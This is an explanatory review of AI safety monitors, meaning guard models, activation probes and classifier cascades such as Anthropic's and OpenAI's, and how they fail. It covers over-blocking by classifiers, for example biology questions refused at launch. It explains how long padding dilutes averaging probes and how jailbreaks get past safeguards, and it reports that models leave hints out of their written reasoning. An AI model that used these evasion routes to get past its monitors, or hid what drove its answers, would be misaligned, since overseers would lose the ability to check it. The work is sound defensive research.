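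Splitting the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, and flagging the whole input if the guard flags any piece, raised the average F1 of those six guards from 65 to 82. This takes more computation but no new training. But a guard that processes one piece at a time can't connect a remark in one piece with a request in another.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guards and found that adding one harmless, irrelevant document changed some of their verdicts.

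The evidence on conversations is mixed. When Chen and colleagues used real chats as filler, the share of harmful messages caught fell from 69% to 27%. But *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard-0.6B separated risky from harmless conversations almost perfectly when given the whole transcript. Those conversations were synthetic and of similar length, so they were probably easier to classify than real ones.

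### What do probes learn?

Probes need much less compute than guard models because they read activations that the monitored model has already computed. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmless instructions and one of harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other messages from the same two collections. But on harmful requests from HarmBench, the probe for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 caught 29%, and the probe for the 70B version caught 13%. When the probes were trained with a different collection of harmful requests, these rates were 7.5% and 0.5%.

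A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. They had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless requests, the probes usually judged them correctly. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

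Yet three of the same models were right on at least 96% of messages when asked whether a request was harmful, so the probes had failed to use an ability the models already had. Narrow training data is a likely reason. When each label has only one collection of examples, anything that distinguishes the two collections also predicts the label.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 18 collections of messages and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when it was trained on data from all 18 collections. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

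Many collections contained only harmful or only harmless messages, so recognizing the source was enough to know the label. To find features that acted as such shortcuts, Fomin calculated

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w

where w is a feature's weight in the probe trained on everything, and w₋ᵢ is its weight with collection i left out. A feature with r near 1 matters whichever collection is missing, while one with r near zero or below depends on a particular collection. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Reweighting the examples and other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

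A probe's performance on new data also depends on how it reads the model. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed each user message with a short instruction to classify it and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, this improved AUC in 22 of 27 comparisons, with average gains of up to about four points. In two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The model writes nothing before the probe is applied, so this method recovers part of the loss on new data without written reasoning.

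*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on new data. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations where the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that words such as "trivial" made too easy to classify. On six other datasets, most of them real, the probes had an average AUC above 0.91.

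The probes perform comparably to language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, some prompted and others trained on the same examples, while using about a millionth of the compute. With false positives limited to 1%, though, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. The filtering also missed some shortcuts. One probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers deleted "emergency".

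### From short to long inputs in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and on conversations, then tested them on inputs padded with code to as many as a million tokens. They also prompted three Gemini models to judge the same inputs.

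| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
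| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% |

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a long prompt can hide a harmful request. Suppose the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero, and a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, while every other token scores −0.5. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 25)/100 = 1.75, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −0.5, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but a million tokens of code can still outweigh the request.

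The redesigned probe takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. In the example, the highest average stays at +4 however long the prompt is. But a longer input gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as the redesign but took 22 times the resources.

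The redesigned probe still missed twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its training included such conversations. It missed 42% of automatically generated adversarial attacks, compared with 21% for Flash.

Larger Gemini models weren't consistently better at catching attacks. The small Flash Lite missed over half of the long attacks, but Pro missed more than Flash in all three attack columns. The results also provide little evidence about reasoning, because Kramár and colleagues gave Pro only a minimal thinking budget.

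### Small size, narrow data or absent reasoning?

Published guards usually differ in size, training data and use of reasoning all at once, so comparing them can't show which of these caused a loss. Identifying the cause requires an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

*TraceGuard* (2026) tests how training data affects models that check another model's reasoning for tampering. The researchers trained each model either on common-sense problems alone or on arithmetic and symbolic problems as well. With the narrower training, scores on common-sense problems largely held, but a 4B model's F1 on symbolic problems fell by 48 points. A 7B model lost up to 22 points on unfamiliar problems. A 20B model lost only 5 to 9 points at locating the faulty steps, though its overall detection still fell substantially. Narrow data may therefore hurt larger models less, but these three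 models also came from different developers.

McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned language models of different sizes on the same examples. The 1B model did worse than the probes and an 8B model did better, but a 12B model from another family did worse than the 8B one. The researchers suspect they hadn't tuned the 12B model's training well enough.

The experiments by Islam and colleagues are the most informative about the effect of reasoning, because they trained one 8B model on the same data with and without reasoning. The label-only version and the best reasoning version both lost about nine F1 points on sources they hadn't been trained on. Na's comparison also isolates the effect of reasoning, but it mostly covers familiar sources.

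This suggests that narrow training data causes more of the loss than the lack of reasoning does, at least when the new data covers well-known harms. The result could differ for other languages and long inputs, where none of the studies compared the same guard with its reasoning on and off.

### What broader training repairs

Broader training data works well when developers know what to add, such as long inputs or more languages. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run. With more examples, the probes beat the best prompted language model, which had 70 billion parameters, though the comparison favours the probes because the language models weren't trained on those examples.

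Broader training needn't harm performance on familiar messages. *UniGuard* (2026) adapted a 0.6B guard to judge multi-turn conversations and records of AI agents' actions as well as single messages, which lowered its average F1 on eight standard tests by only 0.35 points. Adding data was only part of the solution. The method also trains the guard to represent different versions of a case similarly and corrects its confidence. Without those two additions, F1 on the more complex tests fell by 13 points.

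It is harder to tell how well broad training prepares a guard for kinds of input its developers didn't include. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that a 4B guard for web agents was about 93% accurate on the domains it had trained on and 90.8% on domains left out of training. But all five domains came from the same benchmark, so the held-out cases still shared its format. Fomin left out whole collections with their own formats and sources, and the probes lost at least eight points of AUC even after training on all the other collections.

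## What happens to confidence and to explanations?

A guard model usually gives each message a score, such as the probability that it is harmful, and flags the message if the score passes a threshold. F1 measures performance at only one threshold, and operators who worry about false alarms often need a higher one. On a service with ten million harmless messages a day, a guard that flags just 1% of them blocks 100,000. Raising the threshold helps only if harmful messages tend to score higher than harmless ones, and reasoning can make this ordering less reliable even while it improves the verdicts.

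### Better accuracy, worse recall

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared how well models with and without reasoning judge whether prompts and replies are safe and detect hallucinations, meaning answers that the documents supplied with a question don't support. They prompted five ordinary language models and three reasoning models to do both tasks, and tested three more models, each trained for one of the tasks. To get a score, they supplied the opening words of the model's verdict, either immediately or after its reasoning, and measured the probabilities of the two possible labels.

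The table shows the results for an 8B Llama model trained on GuardReasoner's data, averaged over nine safety tests.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Harmful cases caught at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Harmful cases caught at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Harmful cases caught at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |

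Reasoning made the guard more accurate, but at the strictest setting it caught about a third as many harmful cases with reasoning as without. On XSTest replies, it caught none with reasoning and 78% without. The training examples all contained reasoning, and both columns seem to come from the same trained model. If so, the guard, like DT-Guard, had not been trained to answer without reasoning, which makes the lead it had at strict thresholds when it skipped reasoning more impressive.

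At a 1% false positive rate, all eleven models did better on average without reasoning, but the gap varied widely. On safety, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 8% with reasoning and 32% without, while an untrained 8B Llama caught 30% with reasoning and 32% without. Reasoning didn't always improve accuracy. On safety, it slightly lowered the accuracy of the untrained Llama and of a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

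There were also exceptions on single datasets. K2-Think caught 41% of the harmful Aegis prompts with reasoning and 28% without. On CovidQA, a hallucination test, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the hallucinated answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it flagged only 2.4% of the good answers even at the default threshold, so it had few false alarms to remove.

### How confident mistakes spoil the ranking

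Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score at that point. For one harmless message from ToxicChat, the probability of being unsafe went from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average probability across all the harmless messages that a model ended up flagging rose steadily towards certainty.

This average makes reasoning look slightly worse than it is, because it includes only cases that ended badly. Without reasoning, the untrained 8B Llama wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless messages. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms, so the total fell by more than half. But the messages that were still wrongly flagged scored as high as clearly harmful ones.

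Suppose a guard scores ten messages, five of them harmful, first directly and then after reasoning.

| Message | Truth | Direct score | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | harmful | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| C | harmful | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| D | harmful | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| E | harmful | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| F | harmless | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| G | harmless | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| H | harmless | 0.30 | 0.02 |
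| I | harmless | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| J | harmless | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the direct scores give six correct verdicts and the scores after reasoning give eight. Now suppose the operator can't accept any false alarms. With the direct scores, the threshold has to be above F's 0.60, and the guard still catches A, B and C. With the scores after reasoning, the threshold has to be above 0.98, and the guard catches only A. If F had scored 0.60 after reasoning too, the guard would have caught four of the five harmful messages.

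Pushing scores towards 0 or 1 does harm only when mistakes land among the highest scores or when it creates ties, which no threshold can separate. If the messages stayed in the same order, the operator could move the threshold and catch exactly as many harmful ones. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard for text and images were at zero or one, and that the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at 1% false positives. With text alone, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases at the same false positive rate, and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%.

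### Is reasoning always the cause?

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also links reasoning to extreme scores, in language models that grade other models' answers. After a chain of thought, these models often put more of their probability on a single grade. Removing the reasoning spread the probability out and often improved the grading.

But how developers train a model also seems to matter. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 models on science and maths questions. Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, already made many models put nearly all the probability on one answer. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several answers in their reasoning and kept a useful spread of probability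 across them. That spread may not carry over to moderation, since the DeepSeek model that Chegini and colleagues tested caught 22% of harmful messages with reasoning and 40% without it.

Skipping the reasoning removes one source of false confidence, but a fast classifier's confidence scores can still be unreliable, so developers have to check them. Na's label-only ResponseGuard is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities are close to how often it is right, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points. But *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guards in its tests, had less reliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than the study's own guard did.

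A model's internal states may also still carry uncertainty that its output no longer shows. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which generates reasoning before it answers. In that version, solutions with errors looked more certain, word by word, than correct ones. Yet probes on the internal states detected errors about equally well in both versions.

### Attempts to get the ranking back

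The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be more cautious. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate. Similar instructions helped other reasoning models, but those models still did better without reasoning.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. QwQ-32B's stated numbers caught 15.5% of harmful cases with reasoning and 10% without, while its label probabilities without reasoning caught 30.6%. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which creates ties. More reasoning doesn't reliably improve these self-assessments. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models were generally better calibrated after solving a problem than before, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much worse calibrated on logic problems.

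Averaging the scores from the two modes was the most promising remedy. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues conclude that the combination consistently matches or beats the better mode, but their safety results are less favourable.

| Harmful cases caught at 1% false positives | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both scores |
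|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging gained at most about a point over the direct score and lost three points with the largest model. It did keep most of the accuracy that reasoning adds, but it requires the model to reason about every message, so it is no use to an operator who needs fast verdicts.

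Müller and colleagues found one measure that stayed well calibrated on their questions: how often a model reached the same answer across ten samples. Sampling repeatedly is also slow, and it may not help with reasoning guards. Na's resampling changed so few verdicts that the samples would probably agree almost completely on most messages, including those the guard got wrong.

### Explanations on demand

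Reasoning guards have a clearer advantage when someone wants to know why a message was blocked. A fast classifier may return only "harmful, 0.93". Without knowing which rule the message broke or how the classifier interpreted it, the sender has nothing specific to dispute. Na argues against reasoning guards on other grounds, but accepts that written reasons help an auditor even when they don't change the verdict, and suggests producing them only when someone asks.

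LR-Guard can reconstruct reasoning for its verdicts on demand. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes a second set of trained weights that uses the guard's internal states for the prompt and its 32 slots to generate the case for "safe", the case for "unsafe" or the deliberation. These weights were trained to reproduce the text that the teacher model, ARBITER, had generated for the same prompt. A verdict with the reconstructed reasoning takes 2.8 seconds, compared with 9.8 for ARBITER.

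The reconstructions' average similarity to the originals was between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the training and test data, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. These scores are hard to interpret because two texts about the same prompt in the same format will be similar even if they argue differently. The researchers didn't compare the reconstructions with texts written from the prompt alone.

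One annotator also compared 100 reconstructions with ARBITER's text. Of these, 89 preserved the essential meaning of the case for "safe", 95 that of the case for "unsafe" and 84 that of the deliberation, while 72 preserved all three. In 15 reconstructions, the deliberation didn't match the guard's verdict, so someone appealing the decision would have received an explanation that didn't support it. ARBITER's own deliberations failed to match its labels about as often on another dataset, so the student may have inherited the problem.

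### Why a good explanation can be about the wrong thing

Swapping the slots' internal states between prompts changed LR-Guard's confidence in its verdicts, so the slots affect what it decides. But this doesn't show that the reconstructed text describes what they contributed. A more direct test would be to reconstruct the reasoning after each swap. If the verdict changed but the explanation didn't, the explanation would be about the prompt rather than the decision.

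Training rewards the reconstruction for matching what ARBITER wrote, regardless of what led LR-Guard to its own verdict, so the reconstruction may well not reflect LR-Guard's actual reasons. Suppose someone asks how to build a bomb, and a guard flags the request only because it contains the word "bomb". A reconstruction trained on a careful teacher would still give a sensible reason, that the instructions could help someone hurt people. The verdict is right, but an auditor who reads the explanation won't discover the shortcut.

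In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found this kind of problem in general tools that translate a model's internal states into words. The tests asked for facts related to the input, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3, the better of two tools answered 64% correctly, the same as a plain model given only the input text. In further experiments, when the translating model had learned a fact that the model under study hadn't, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

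Liu and colleagues gave RealGuard a separate explainer, a 1B model that takes both the conversation and the guard's latent states as input. They report that it did somewhat better than a version given only the conversation. A language model judged up to 87.73% of the explanations acceptable.

That figure deserves some caution, because fluent reasoning can make a language model acting as judge more likely to accept an answer. In one test from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of another model's answers when given the answers alone and 93.6% when also given the reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

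### Was the written reasoning true to begin with?

A reconstructed explanation can't be better than the text it imitates. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two common ways explanations fall short of this: the model includes something that didn't affect its answer, or leaves out something that did.

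Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves something out by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and others in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer, and they sometimes correct a mistake internally while leaving it in the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models give substantially more faithful explanations than non-reasoning models, though that comparison covered only one kind of hint. The chess players' accounts were similarly unreliable, since they believed they were looking for a shorter mate while their eyes stayed on the familiar one.

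How much a model's written reasoning can be trusted seems to depend on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model from their internal states. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions with several steps, the models appeared to be working the answer out. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions but only 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two other studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

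If most moderation is easy, much of what reasoning guards write may be justification for a verdict already reached, as Na argues. But the scores Chegini and colleagues recorded along the chain count against the strongest version of this claim. The probability of harm for the harmless ToxicChat message rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning, and hundreds of other verdicts changed when the same Llama model reasoned. The probability also rose during false alarms in their trained guard, which had learned from the same data as the guard Na studied. At least some verdicts therefore depend on the written reasoning, and it makes some of them worse.

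Written reasons can also be false. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, checked the reasons models gave when judging memes. With a 7B model using ordinary reasoning, the image supported only 73% to 81% of the visual details in the explanations, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, a method that lets a 32B model zoom in on the image raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 69% to 83%, while the share of supported details fell from 81% to 74%.

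How much a developer loses by giving up written reasoning depends on who needs it. A person who appeals a decision wants to know whether the policy justifies it, and can dispute any false detail in a written justification. A reasoning model that reads the policy and the message can write that justification afterwards, even if a fast classifier made the decision. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know what caused the verdict, and can get better evidence by changing the message and rerunning the classifier than by reading an explanation. McKenzie and colleagues showed that their probe relied on the word "emergency" by deleting it. A fast classifier uses so little compute that an auditor can run such tests on thousands of variations.

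## Can a fast classifier pass the hard cases to a slower reasoner?

An operator can combine the two kinds of judgment in a cascade, where a fast detector screens every message and passes a small share of them to a slower one that uses more compute. Most users then get an instant verdict. This works only if the fast detector passes on the cases that need reasoning.

### What the fast stage misses

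Suppose a fast classifier passes on a share r₁ of the harmful messages, and a reasoner flags a share r₂ of the harmful messages it receives. Then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the classifier and the reasoner on one message, and e is the share of all messages that the classifier passes to the reasoner.

In a hypothetical set of a million chatbot exchanges, 1,000 are harmful. Of those, 900 involve familiar kinds of harm and 100 involve a kind that nobody foresaw. The reasoner catches 95% of both, wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless exchanges, and costs 100 times as much per exchange as the classifier. With a strict threshold, the classifier passes the reasoner 80% of the familiar harms, 20% of the new ones and 1% of the harmless exchanges. With a loose threshold, it passes on 98%, 60% and 10%, respectively.

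| Threshold | Sent to the reasoner | Familiar harms caught | New harms caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10,730 | 684 of 900 | 19 of 100 | 10 | 2.1 million |
| Loose | 100,842 | 838 of 900 | 57 of 100 | 100 | 11.1 million |
| No classifier, reasoner examines everything | 1,000,000 | 855 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 999 | 100 million |

The strict cascade catches 70% of harms overall but only 19% of the new ones. Even a perfect reasoner would catch just one more new harm, because the classifier never passes it the other 80. Loosening the classifier's threshold triples the number of new harms caught but costs about five times as much.

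The classifier can use a loose threshold because its false alarms add only computation and perhaps a short delay. If it had to block messages by itself, the same threshold would block 99,900 harmless exchanges.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cascade developed from Constitutional Classifiers, a system introduced in 2025. Developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules might allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making restricted chemicals. The developers then generate synthetic examples from these rules and use them to train classifiers.

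According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced these costs. Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and replies with one that judges each reply together with the request. This made the system harder to break but raised its compute cost by half. Anthropic then added a classifier about a third the size to screen traffic first. Its threshold was loose enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks Anthropic had recorded, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

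If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more was to reduce the compute used by the first stage. The final version uses a probe, which needs almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure.

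Anthropic tested each version by paying people to try to break it. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
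| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of testing the final version, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this version the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts are too small to show this. At the previous cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could be chance. The evidence that the final version costs less is much stronger, and the testers found no sign that the saving weakened the system.

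The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage and the system would refuse about 500, so the second stage clears about 99% of what it receives. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the cascade, since the rebuilt version of the older design in the table refused only 0.073%.

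The larger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples, doesn't reason in writing either. If the constitution omits a kind of harm, neither stage has learned about it from the examples.

The two stages make somewhat different mistakes, probably because the probe reads Claude's internal states and the classifier reads the text. To benefit from this, the system averages their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. But it does this only for exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier, so when the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the classifier cannot correct the error.

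### Updates to Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic retrained its classifiers at least twice in the summer of 2026, after releasing a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When researchers at Amazon reported a way around these safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

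The biology classifier had the opposite problem, blocking almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then made new training data and retrained the classifier. This reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%.

When these classifiers flag a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. The user still gets a reply, and the weaker model can do less damage if the request was harmful. But this is a different kind of cascade, because the second model limits the consequences of a classifier's mistake without checking whether the classifier made one.

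### Screening by topic

OpenAI's cascade does have a reasoner as its second stage. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall first pick out content on the subject. Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning model, then checks that content against a detailed list of categories.

These small classifiers have an easier task than Anthropic's probe because they only have to recognize that a message is about biology, whereas the probe has to recognize that something is wrong with it. A message about an unforeseen way to misuse biology is still about biology, so it has a good chance of reaching the reasoner. If the rules on biology change, OpenAI can edit the policy that Safety Reasoner reads without changing the small classifiers. The main weakness is that a new kind of harm may arise in a subject that no classifier covers.

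Screening by topic also sends the reasoner many harmless questions. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total computation, while Anthropic reports about 1% for its new classifiers. OpenAI's figure also includes checks on images and video, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of how much computation it takes to reason about so much content. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. Sometimes it sends the reply while Safety Reasoner is still working and steps in afterwards if necessary.

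OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't give the small classifiers' recall, so we can't calculate how much harm the cascade misses. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes automated systems that provide some backup by looking for unsafe patterns across conversations, which could reveal harm that isn't apparent in any single exchange.

### Can a classifier tell that a case is new?

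A classifier could also escalate the cases it is unsure about, whatever their subject. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a simple version. The classifier gives each message a score s between 0 and 1. For a chosen margin δ, the system blocks the message when s > 0.5 + δ, allows it when s < 0.5 − δ, and escalates it otherwise.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar rule with probes that detect cyberattack requests. They accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low, and sent roughly the middle 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Past a certain point, sending Flash more cases made the results worse.

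Na found that reasoning guards' scores pile up near 0 and 1, so fast classifiers are better suited to this role. But the rule only catches errors when the classifier's score is uncertain. On new cases, the classifier may be wrong with a confident score, and the case is then not passed to the slower model. The averaging probe in the earlier example gave a very long prompt almost the same score whether or not it contained a harmful request, so this kind of cascade would let the request through without sending it to Flash.

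*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports a cascade that appears to work well on familiar material. Its first stage is a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which sends any query where its confidence is below 70% to a slower reasoner. In a live test on Chinese legal and compliance questions, the classifier settled 123 of 130 queries itself, and the whole system made one mistake. But on a general safety benchmark, the same kind of classifier was right only 53% of the time. Even on familiar questions, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. A threshold chosen on the legal questions therefore can't be relied on to catch the classifier's mistakes on other material.

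Another approach is to train a separate model, a router, to predict when to use the larger guard model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeRoute* with the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3. They labelled a message "hard" if the small guard got it wrong and the large one got it right. On replies from WildGuardMix, the small guard had an F1 of 67.0 and the large one 70.9. A perfect router would reach 81.5 while using the large guard on 5.3% of cases. It would beat the large guard alone because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

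The real router's average F1 for identifying hard cases was only 0.50, though a rule based on the small guard's own uncertainty scored just 0.35. Standard methods of calibrating the small guard's confidence lowered that rule's score to between 0.26 and 0.31. Lee and colleagues point out that even perfectly calibrated confidence can't show whether the large guard would do any better.

The router uses the small guard's internal activations. When Lee and colleagues gave it features from a separate language model instead, it overfitted badly, which suggests that the guard's own activations contain useful information about when it is likely to fail. The router did about as well on four tests from other sources as on the two from its training source. But those tests cover well-known harms, and the router has learned where the small guard tends to fail, not how to recognize something new. Lee and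 colleagues warn that it may choose badly if its training examples don't represent the messages it receives.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran a harder test in *CorrectGuard*. They trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct, each time leaving out one of 13 datasets and testing on it. The datasets included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in material a model reads). The three guards missed 46% to 59% of what they should have flagged.

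OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given ten examples, was best at spotting wrong verdicts. Following its corrections raised the weakest guard's accuracy from 58% to as much as 84%. But rejecting a yes-or-no verdict amounts to giving the opposite one, so GPT-5.4 was in effect acting as a better guard. An operator who ran it on every message would no longer have a cheap first stage.

The predictors that needed less compute gave higher scores to verdicts that were more often correct, but their stated probabilities missed the true accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. To keep errors among accepted verdicts to 10%, an operator using the best predictor for each guard could accept only 24% to 36% of all verdicts and would have to send the other 64% to 76% to something slower. Anthropic's probe passes on only 5.5%, although Anthropic's system deals with a much narrower range of harms and these guards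 were doing badly to begin with.

### How surgeons slow down

People face a similar problem when a routine task stops being routine. In *Slowing down when you should* (2007), Carol-anne Moulton and colleagues argued that an important part of medical expertise is knowing when to switch from automatic to effortful thinking. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, a later paper on chess players, illustrates this with a surgeon who can listen to music during a standard operation but has to stop and think when they find unexpected anatomy.

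Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *'Slowing down When You Should'*, interviewed 28 surgeons and found two main triggers for slowing down. Surgeons plan some of these moments before the operation, for instance because a step is delicate or a scan looked abnormal. Other moments follow a surprise, such as a tumour stuck to the surrounding tissue. OpenAI's topic classifiers resemble the planned moments, since the company decides in advance that biology deserves a closer look. Escalating uncertain cases is an attempt to imitate the response to surprise.

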